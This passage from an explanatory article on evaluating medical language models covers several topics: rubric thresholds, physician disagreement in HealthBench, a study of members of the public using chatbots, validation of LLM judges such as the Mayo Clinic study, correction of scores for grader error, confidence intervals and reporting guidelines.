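The threshold of 10 comes from doctors' performance. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored their answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which Zheng's team rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers would get no credit. Zheng's team is careful not to call the threshold a safety standard, and readers shouldn't treat it as one.

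Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models, which met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but had a CACS@10 of only 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap of about 20 percentage points comes from the formula, although they see it as a sign that many answers meet scattered criteria without reaching the threshold. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.6 per case. If it had met exactly that many in every case, none of its answers would have been below the threshold, but its CACS@10 would still have been only 6.6 / 21 = 31.6%, close to its actual score of 32.9%.

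The formula also rewards uneven performance. A model that meets 15 criteria in every case scores 28.6%, while one that meets 5 in half the cases and 25 in the other half scores 38.1%, even though both average 15. Every answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero, so falling further below 10 doesn't lower the score. Most people would want a minimum standard to penalize uneven performance instead. The share of answers that reach the threshold would show the difference (100% for the steady model and 50% for the uneven one), so it is worth reporting next to CACS@10.

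The more detailed results are better evidence that models fall short on the specifics of a case. Averaged over all models, answers met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and safety disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of the case. About 9% of all answers (2,608) were near misses that met 8 or 9 criteria, and four-fifths of what they missed was specific to the case. In one case, a patient on immunotherapy for cancer probably had lung inflammation caused by the drug, and every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. A rubric made up mostly of general criteria would have hidden these gaps.

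CACS@10 gives a dangerous omission the same score as a trivial one, since all the criteria count equally and none has negative points. Zheng's team leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Rubrics like these are also expensive. A physician took about 8 to 16 hours to write a case, a review by another physician took 2 to 4 more, and the whole set cost roughly 1.6 million yuan.

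### When doctors disagree

The original warfarin answer scored 8% on the invented rubric because it didn't ask about other medicines. A doctor could reasonably mark that criterion differently, since the answer begins "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin", and some readers would take this to mean that the advice depends on the patient's medicines. Changing that one mark raises the score to 42%.

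OpenAI has published physicians' marks for part of HealthBench, which show how often physicians disagree about the same answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. In 22.5% of cases, at least one physician marked the criterion as met and at least one marked it as not met. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would produce, but by less than the 22.5% figure suggests.

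Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the marks among its possible sources.

| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else, specific to the case | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria, and the length of the answers didn't explain much either.

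The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. The statistical model had no term for the answer itself, so when two physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another did not, that difference also went into the remainder. The split rate allows a rough estimate of the disagreement. The variance between two physicians' marks on the same answer is on average half the split rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement over the same answer therefore makes up about 60% of all the variation, and the rest comes from the criteria and from real differences between answers.

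The analysis also helps explain the splits. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether there was uncertainty and what kind. The odds in the table are the share of cases that split divided by the share that did not.

| Type of conversation | Split rate | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
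| Facts are missing or the wording is unclear | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Doctors here did not disagree most where the medical evidence was unsettled, plausibly because doctors who know that it is unsettled agree that a good answer should say so. When a fact about the patient is missing, though, each doctor has to imagine the patient. One may picture a healthy 68-year-old and another someone who takes many prescription drugs, and they will then judge the advice on ibuprofen differently.

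The types of uncertainty explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. The finding also comes from comparing different conversations, so it doesn't prove that adding the missing facts would lead the physicians to agree. Having physicians mark the same answers with and without those facts would test this directly.

The small number of graders is a more serious limit. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two, so nearly every split is a tie. A tie could mean that half of all doctors would pass the answer, or that almost all would and one grader failed it but would pass it on another day. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate differences of opinion between physicians from a physician's own inconsistency. That inconsistency can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed as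 abnormal but not cancerous repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What disagreement does to a "correct" mark

Two equally competent physicians marking the same answers agree about 77.5% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with a single physician 78% of the time therefore matches that physician's marks about as well as a colleague would.

Replacing one physician with another would often change the verdict on a particular answer, but it would barely change an average over thousands of answers, because physicians differ little in overall strictness. A mark of "correct", like a wording score, is therefore more reliable in a large average than as a judgement on a single answer.

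One remedy is to keep every doctor's mark and report two scores, one for the items on which the doctors agreed and one for those on which they split. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this kind of separation because siding with a minority of doctors is a different kind of mistake from contradicting all of them. Another remedy is partial credit. If one of two doctors accepts that the warfarin answer takes other medicines into account, the answer gets 4 of the 8 points for that criterion, and its score is 6 / 24 = 25%. Partial credit gives a single score but hides that neither doctor would have given the answer 25%.

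The finding on missing facts suggests clarifying the question or the rubric before hiring more graders, which would cost more. If a test measures medical knowledge, the question should include the patient's age, medicines and relevant history, so that all the doctors judge advice for the same person. If it measures how a model handles incomplete questions, the rubric should make that explicit with a criterion such as the one on asking about other medicines.

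### When members of the public ask the questions

In real use, nobody fills in a question's missing details before the model answers it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each person had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions behind that choice.

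To build the reference standard, three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed possible conditions, and the team counted a participant as right for naming any condition on the combined list. This makes the standard dependable, but it also means the study excludes situations in which doctors would have disagreed about what to do.

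Bean's team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full case, the model named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
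| In conversation with a participant, the model named one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Given the full case, the model chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the chatbots did much worse than the models on their own. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final responses included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% had the right level of care. People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

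Some of the loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

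More of the loss came after the model had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants had to choose among them, and the conditions they listed had a precision of 38.7%, which was only slightly better. The models' score of about 95% on full cases doesn't reflect this problem, because it counts an answer as right if it names at least one relevant condition, however many irrelevant ones it also names.

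Tests without real participants poorly predicted these results. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean's team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than real people did. Across scenarios, their performance was only weakly related to that of real participants in choosing the level of care, and unrelated in naming conditions.

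The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may be better at asking for facts that people leave out, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The participants were also paid to imagine symptoms they didn't have, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly. But medical knowledge doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows of the table, because the models were the same in both. Accuracy on complete, well-written cases shows what a model can do when it has all the information it needs, and a study that reports it should make clear who wrote the questions.

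## Checking the grader and the statistical uncertainty

A score can be inaccurate because the grader makes mistakes or because the limited sample of answers may be unusually easy or hard. Researchers can estimate the size of both errors and correct for some of the grader's, but only if clinicians have marked some of the same answers.

### Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same mark from two graders. It can be high by luck, since two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

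kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. If two clinicians each pass 95 of 100 answers and give the same mark to 92, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, so kappa is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) = 0.16. If each passes 50 answers and they still agree on 92, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84.

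*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore also reports raw agreement, because kappa can be low when most answers get the same mark, even if the graders usually agree. But the low kappa in the example is still informative. Each clinician failed five answers, but they agreed on only one of these failures, so they would be a poor pair for finding bad answers.

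For ordered ratings, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "poor" and "excellent" more heavily than one between "good" and "excellent". For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Suppose a clinician gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is always one point stricter, which leaves the ordinary correlation at 1 but lowers the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement to 0.77. Another version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant differences and would give 1, so a paper should name the version it uses.

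Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of graders and most kinds of scale. By convention, values above 0.67 are acceptable and values above 0.80 are good.

### Validating an LLM judge

McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers use the same judge throughout a study, choose one from a different model family than the models it grades, and have people mark a sample of the same answers. The agreement among these people serves as the baseline.

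The baseline is necessary because clinicians disagree, as they did over the HealthBench answers. NOHARM's automatic grader and MedHELM's panel of judges both met the baseline, though MedHELM's was low.

The baseline for agreement between clinicians must come from the same kind of text that the grader will check. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays. They agreed on 88.5% of the short claims taken from a model's text, but on only 66.6% of the sentences that doctors had written. The work took 1,618 hours, and most teams validate on a sample because checking everything takes so long.

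A judge from the same family as the model it grades may have the same gaps in knowledge, and so mark that model's errors as correct. It may also give higher scores to answers in that model's style. Genovese and colleagues report that a GPT-4 judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by people, even where human graders preferred the summaries by people.

The team should also finalize the judge's prompt before the validation. If they adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with the clinicians on a set of answers, the agreement on that set will overestimate the agreement on other answers.

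### The Mayo Clinic study

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) validated a judge on real conversations in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with an AI assistant that answers questions about operations and recovery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

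| | Handled properly | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Question within the assistant's scope | True positive: 884 | False negative: 324 |
| Message outside its scope | True negative: 44 | False positive: 33 |

A true negative here is a message outside the assistant's scope, such as a question about insurance, that the assistant properly declined or redirected. The physicians could count these because each message involved one decision.

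The labels can mislead, however, because a wrong answer to a question within the assistant's scope counts as a false negative. The published precision of 96.4% is 884 / (884 + 33), which leaves out the 324 in-scope questions that the assistant answered wrongly, incompletely or not at all. It handled only 73.2% of in-scope questions properly, a figure the paper reports as sensitivity.

The judge was a language model that sorted the same exchanges by the same rules. Collaco's team had refined the judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians made up, and did not change it afterwards. The judge chose the same label as the physicians in 1,196 exchanges (93.1%), with a kappa of 0.852.

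The team then merged the labels. True positives and true negatives became "correct", and the other two became "incorrect".

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

"Correct" is the positive class in this table. The judge's sensitivity is therefore the share of correct responses that it passed, 878 / 928 = 94.6%, and its specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it failed, 322 / 357 = 90.2%. A true negative here is an incorrect response that the judge failed, which differs from a true negative in the four-way table.

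The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the assistant's accuracy was 71.1% according to the judge and 72.2% according to the physicians. For safety, though, the 35 bad responses that the judge passed matter more than the average. If doctors reviewed only the responses that the judge failed, they would miss about a tenth of the bad ones. Reviewing the 50 good responses that it failed would only take extra time. The judge had marked half of those as incomplete or not specific enough.

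The judge and the assistant ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This does not invalidate the agreement figures, because the physicians' marks were independent and any errors caused by a shared weakness would already be among the 35 counted. But the judge's error rates might differ for another company's assistant.

### Other judges do less well

The Mayo result is near the top of the published range. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared those that reported agreement with human experts.

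| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The judges did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones such as counselling. Small changes in what they judged, or in how agreement was defined, could also greatly change the results. One judge had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Another agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

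Judges' agreement with humans also varies by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with psychosis. Their overall kappas against the human consensus were between 0.56 and 0.75, but those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Genovese and colleagues describe a test of five judges on answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges' marks matched the clinicians' 97.6% of the time for agreement with the scientific consensus, but 68.2% for missing content and 70.0% for the extent of possible harm. A judge that is reliable on factual errors may be unreliable on omissions, so each criterion needs its own validation.

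Judges can also show almost no agreement with each other. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study by Nasser in which Krippendorff's alpha between language models was about 0.042 for absolute scores, although each model was consistent with itself. Their own five judges differed widely on the same medical answers. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm were 2.08 times the panel average, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's scores for informational harm were 0.40 times the average.

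*MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, compared three judges on 200 samples and found low agreement on both scores and rankings. Differences in strictness alone would not explain this, because a stricter judge would still rank the answers in the same order.

These results are compatible with the Mayo study, whose judge chose between defined categories and could refer to examples and approved medical guidance. A score from 0 to 1 for "social harm" lacks such definitions, so each model may interpret 0.3 differently. Still, two judges that barely agree with each other cannot both agree well with clinicians. A good result therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and task that were tested, and does not justify using a different judge.

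A judge can be consistent with itself and still be wrong, so consistency can't replace validation. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer in a pair would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges with an alpha above 0.95 across repeated runs that were also severely biased towards an answer because of its position in a pair.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

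The answers that a judge passes include correct answers that it recognises and wrong ones that it misses. If *θ* is the true accuracy, then

measured accuracy = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

With the Mayo judge's error rates, a system that is right 98% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 0.98 × 0.946 + 0.02 × 0.098 = 92.9%.

| True accuracy | Accuracy measured by the judge |
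|---|---|
| 30% | 35.2% |
| 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 80% | 77.6% |
| 90% | 86.1% |
| 98% | 92.9% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The judge overestimates accuracy for systems whose true accuracy is below about 64.5% and underestimates it for those above, because its two kinds of error cancel out only at that point. It also shrinks differences between systems by about 15%, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5.

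Solving the equation for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the Mayo judge measured an accuracy of 80%, the corrected figure would be (0.80 + 0.902 − 1) / (0.946 + 0.902 − 1) = 0.702 / 0.848 = 82.8%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked. The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

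- The judge must be better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. This means that sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. If the sum is only slightly more, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in the inputs produce huge changes in the result.
- The calibration set must be independent of the answers that the judge scores, an assumption that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states in its derivation.
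- The judge must make errors at the same rates on both sets.

The last condition is the easiest to break. Suppose two systems are both right 90% of the time, but the judge passes 94.6% of one system's correct answers and only 90% of the other's, perhaps because of the second system's style. Their measured accuracies would be 86.1% and 82.0%. Applying the same correction to both would slightly widen this false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this assumption. Checking it requires clinicians to mark some answers from each system.

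With this judge, even a perfect system should score only about 94.6%, so a measured accuracy of 96% would correct to an impossible 101.7%. The cause could be chance, or the judge may be more lenient with this system.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. With values from the ends of their published intervals, a measured accuracy of 80% could be corrected to anything from 80.7% to 84.7%. A small calibration set makes the uncertainty much larger. If clinicians marked only 50 answers and found 14 of them wrong, and the judge marked 13 of those 14 as wrong, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 66% to almost 100%. With the same sensitivity as before, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 85%.

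Another method doesn't require the judge's error rates. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and the judge passes 80% of them. Clinicians mark a random 100 and pass 84, while the judge passes 81 of the same 100. The judge is 3 points too strict on the sample, so the estimate for all the answers is 80 + 3 = 83%. PPI++, a refinement of this idea, adjusts the weight given to the judge's marks. Clinicians have to mark a new sample for each model, because the correction has to come from that model's own answers.

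Clinicians need to mark answers that the judge passed as well as those it failed, because checking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about patients' records, a program marked 78 of the best model's 1,664 answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed all 78 and found that 15 were right, which would raise accuracy from 95.3% to 96.2%. The oncologist did not review most of the answers that the program had passed, so any wrong ones among them would still count as correct.

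### How much a small sample can show

Even with a perfect grader, a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent answers, a good formula is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

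In the hip-replacement study, Consensus Premium answered 15 of 26 questions accurately. The confidence interval runs from about 39% to 74.5%, so the study can't show whether the tool is usually right or usually wrong. GPT-4o answered 25 of 26 accurately, with an interval of 81% to 99%. The intervals do not overlap, so 26 questions were enough to show that GPT-4o did better, but not by how much.

| Number of answers | 95% interval for an accuracy of 80% |
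|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Comparisons are more precise when the systems answer the same questions, because only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. In the Finnish study, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 35 questions that Qwen3 30B got wrong, and wrong on 31 that Qwen3 got right. These counts give no evidence of a real difference (*p* = 0.84 in McNemar's test, which compares them). Against Gemma 3 27B the counts were 70 and 27, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the two accuracies were only 2.6 points apart (95.3% and 92.7%).

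A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were sampled. If the questions are easier than those patients ask, adding more of the same kind narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Claims from the same answer are not independent

A study that checks 100 answers with 13.6 claims each, MedScore's average, has 1,360 verdicts. But a model that misunderstands a question will probably get several claims wrong in the same answer, so each extra claim adds less information than a claim from a new answer. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

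design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation

effective number of claims = all claims / design effect

The correlation measures how much more alike claims from the same answer are than claims from different answers. If it is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 12.6 × 0.2 = 3.52, and the 1,360 claims carry about as much information as 390 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

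| Correlation within an answer | Effective number of claims | Margin of error for a precision of 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,360 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.05 | 834 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.2 | 386 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 186 | ±4.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±6.5 points |

Marking more claims per answer therefore helps less than collecting more answers. Similarly, adding questions from the same patient helps less than adding questions from new patients. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals treat the 1,285 exchanges as independent, although they came from 112 patients. If exchanges from the same patient had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the judge's 93.4% accuracy would widen from 92.0–94.7% to roughly 91.5–95.3%, which would not change their conclusion.

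Researchers can avoid assuming a correlation by using a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole answers or patients at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, combines this with the correction for grader error. It resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times, and each time also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity before applying the Rogan and Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval, which therefore covers uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the estimates of the judge's accuracy.

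### Averages and the weak spots they hide

There are two ways to average claim scores. Suppose one answer has 7 correct claims out of 8, like the warfarin answer, and another has 20 out of 40. Averaging the two precisions gives (87.5% + 50%) / 2 = 68.8%. Pooling all the claims gives 27 / 48 = 56.3%, because the longer answer counts five times as much. The average per answer better describes what a typical patient receives, while the pooled figure gives the chance that a claim picked at random is correct. A few very long answers can dominate the pooled figure. Readers cannot compare a paper's result with others unless the paper says which method it used.

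Either average can hide a serious weakness. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked 14 models up to 21 questions about each of 183 patients' breast cancer records, and listed the permitted answers in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was 94.9% accurate overall, but only 71.8% accurate on whether the cancer had spread to other parts of the body. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.9% overall but 10.7% on whether the patient had received treatment before surgery. Across the 14 models, accuracy on that question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. A hospital that chose a model by its overall accuracy could easily miss a failure on the question its doctors ask most.

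Results for single questions are less certain because they use fewer answers. The 71.8% comes from 78 patients and has an interval of 61% to 81%, and the whole interval is far below the overall score.

The choice of questions can also raise the average. The oncologist who wrote the Finnish reference answers did so twice, two months apart, and Saukkoriipi's team kept only the 87.4% of questions for which the two versions matched. Dropping the others made the reference more reliable, but it probably removed many of the records that were hardest to interpret, so the models' accuracy on all the records would be lower.

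### Running the test more than once

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run gives only one of its possible scores. McKinney and colleagues recommend repeating each case and fixing the settings that control randomness in the output, such as temperature. They also advise using a locked version of the model and starting a new session for each case, so that earlier cases do not influence later answers.

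Fixing the judge's settings reduces the variation in its scores between runs but may not remove it. *MÖVE* set its judge's temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, and the scores still varied. A study can measure this variation by running the judge several times on the same answers and calculating Krippendorff's alpha between the runs, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) does.

Identical output for identical input is also weak evidence of how a model handles different wording. Saukkoriipi's team removed the randomness and asked every question in two ways. The best model gave the same answer to both versions 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases (just under 1%), the answer to one version was right and the answer to the other contained a clinically significant error. Doctors will word their questions in many ways, so this variation is part of the model's real error rate.

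Repeated runs should not be counted as extra questions. The lung disease study asked each model the same 90 questions every day for a week, which gave 630 answers per model. If the correlation between answers to the same question was 0.8, those 630 answers carry about as much information as 109 independent ones. Repetition gives a better estimate of how the model does on those 90 questions, but it can't show how the model would do on others.

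### What a report should state

Three reporting guidelines cover these studies. TRIPOD-LLM is the general one, and its checklist varies with the study's design. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short list of minimum items for studies of accuracy, mainly covering the model's version, the prompts, repeated runs and the independence of the test data. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The table combines the guidelines' main points with the counts readers need to check a score.

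| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version, its settings and the dates of use | Developers change their models, so a product name is not enough to repeat the test |
| The full prompts, and whether each question began a new session | Wording and earlier questions can change the answers |
| The source of the questions, and whether the team used any of them to develop the prompt | Scores are too high on questions that the team has already tuned for |
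| The item counted, the denominator and the reference standard, with its date and country | "Accuracy" has several meanings, and official advice differs |
| How many times each question was asked, and how the team combined the answers | The best of five runs is not comparable with a single run |
| Who graded the answers, whether they knew which system wrote them, and how they settled disagreements | Each can shift the marks |
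| For an LLM judge, its version, its prompt and a table of its marks against clinicians' | Kappa alone is not enough to correct the score |
| Confidence intervals that allow for several claims or questions per answer or patient | Otherwise the intervals are too narrow |
| Results for each type of question, with refusals and blank replies counted separately | An average can hide a dangerous weakness |

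Collaco and colleagues provide most of this, including the judge's settings, its full prompt and the complete table comparing its marks with the physicians'. They leave repeated runs and an analysis by patient to future studies.
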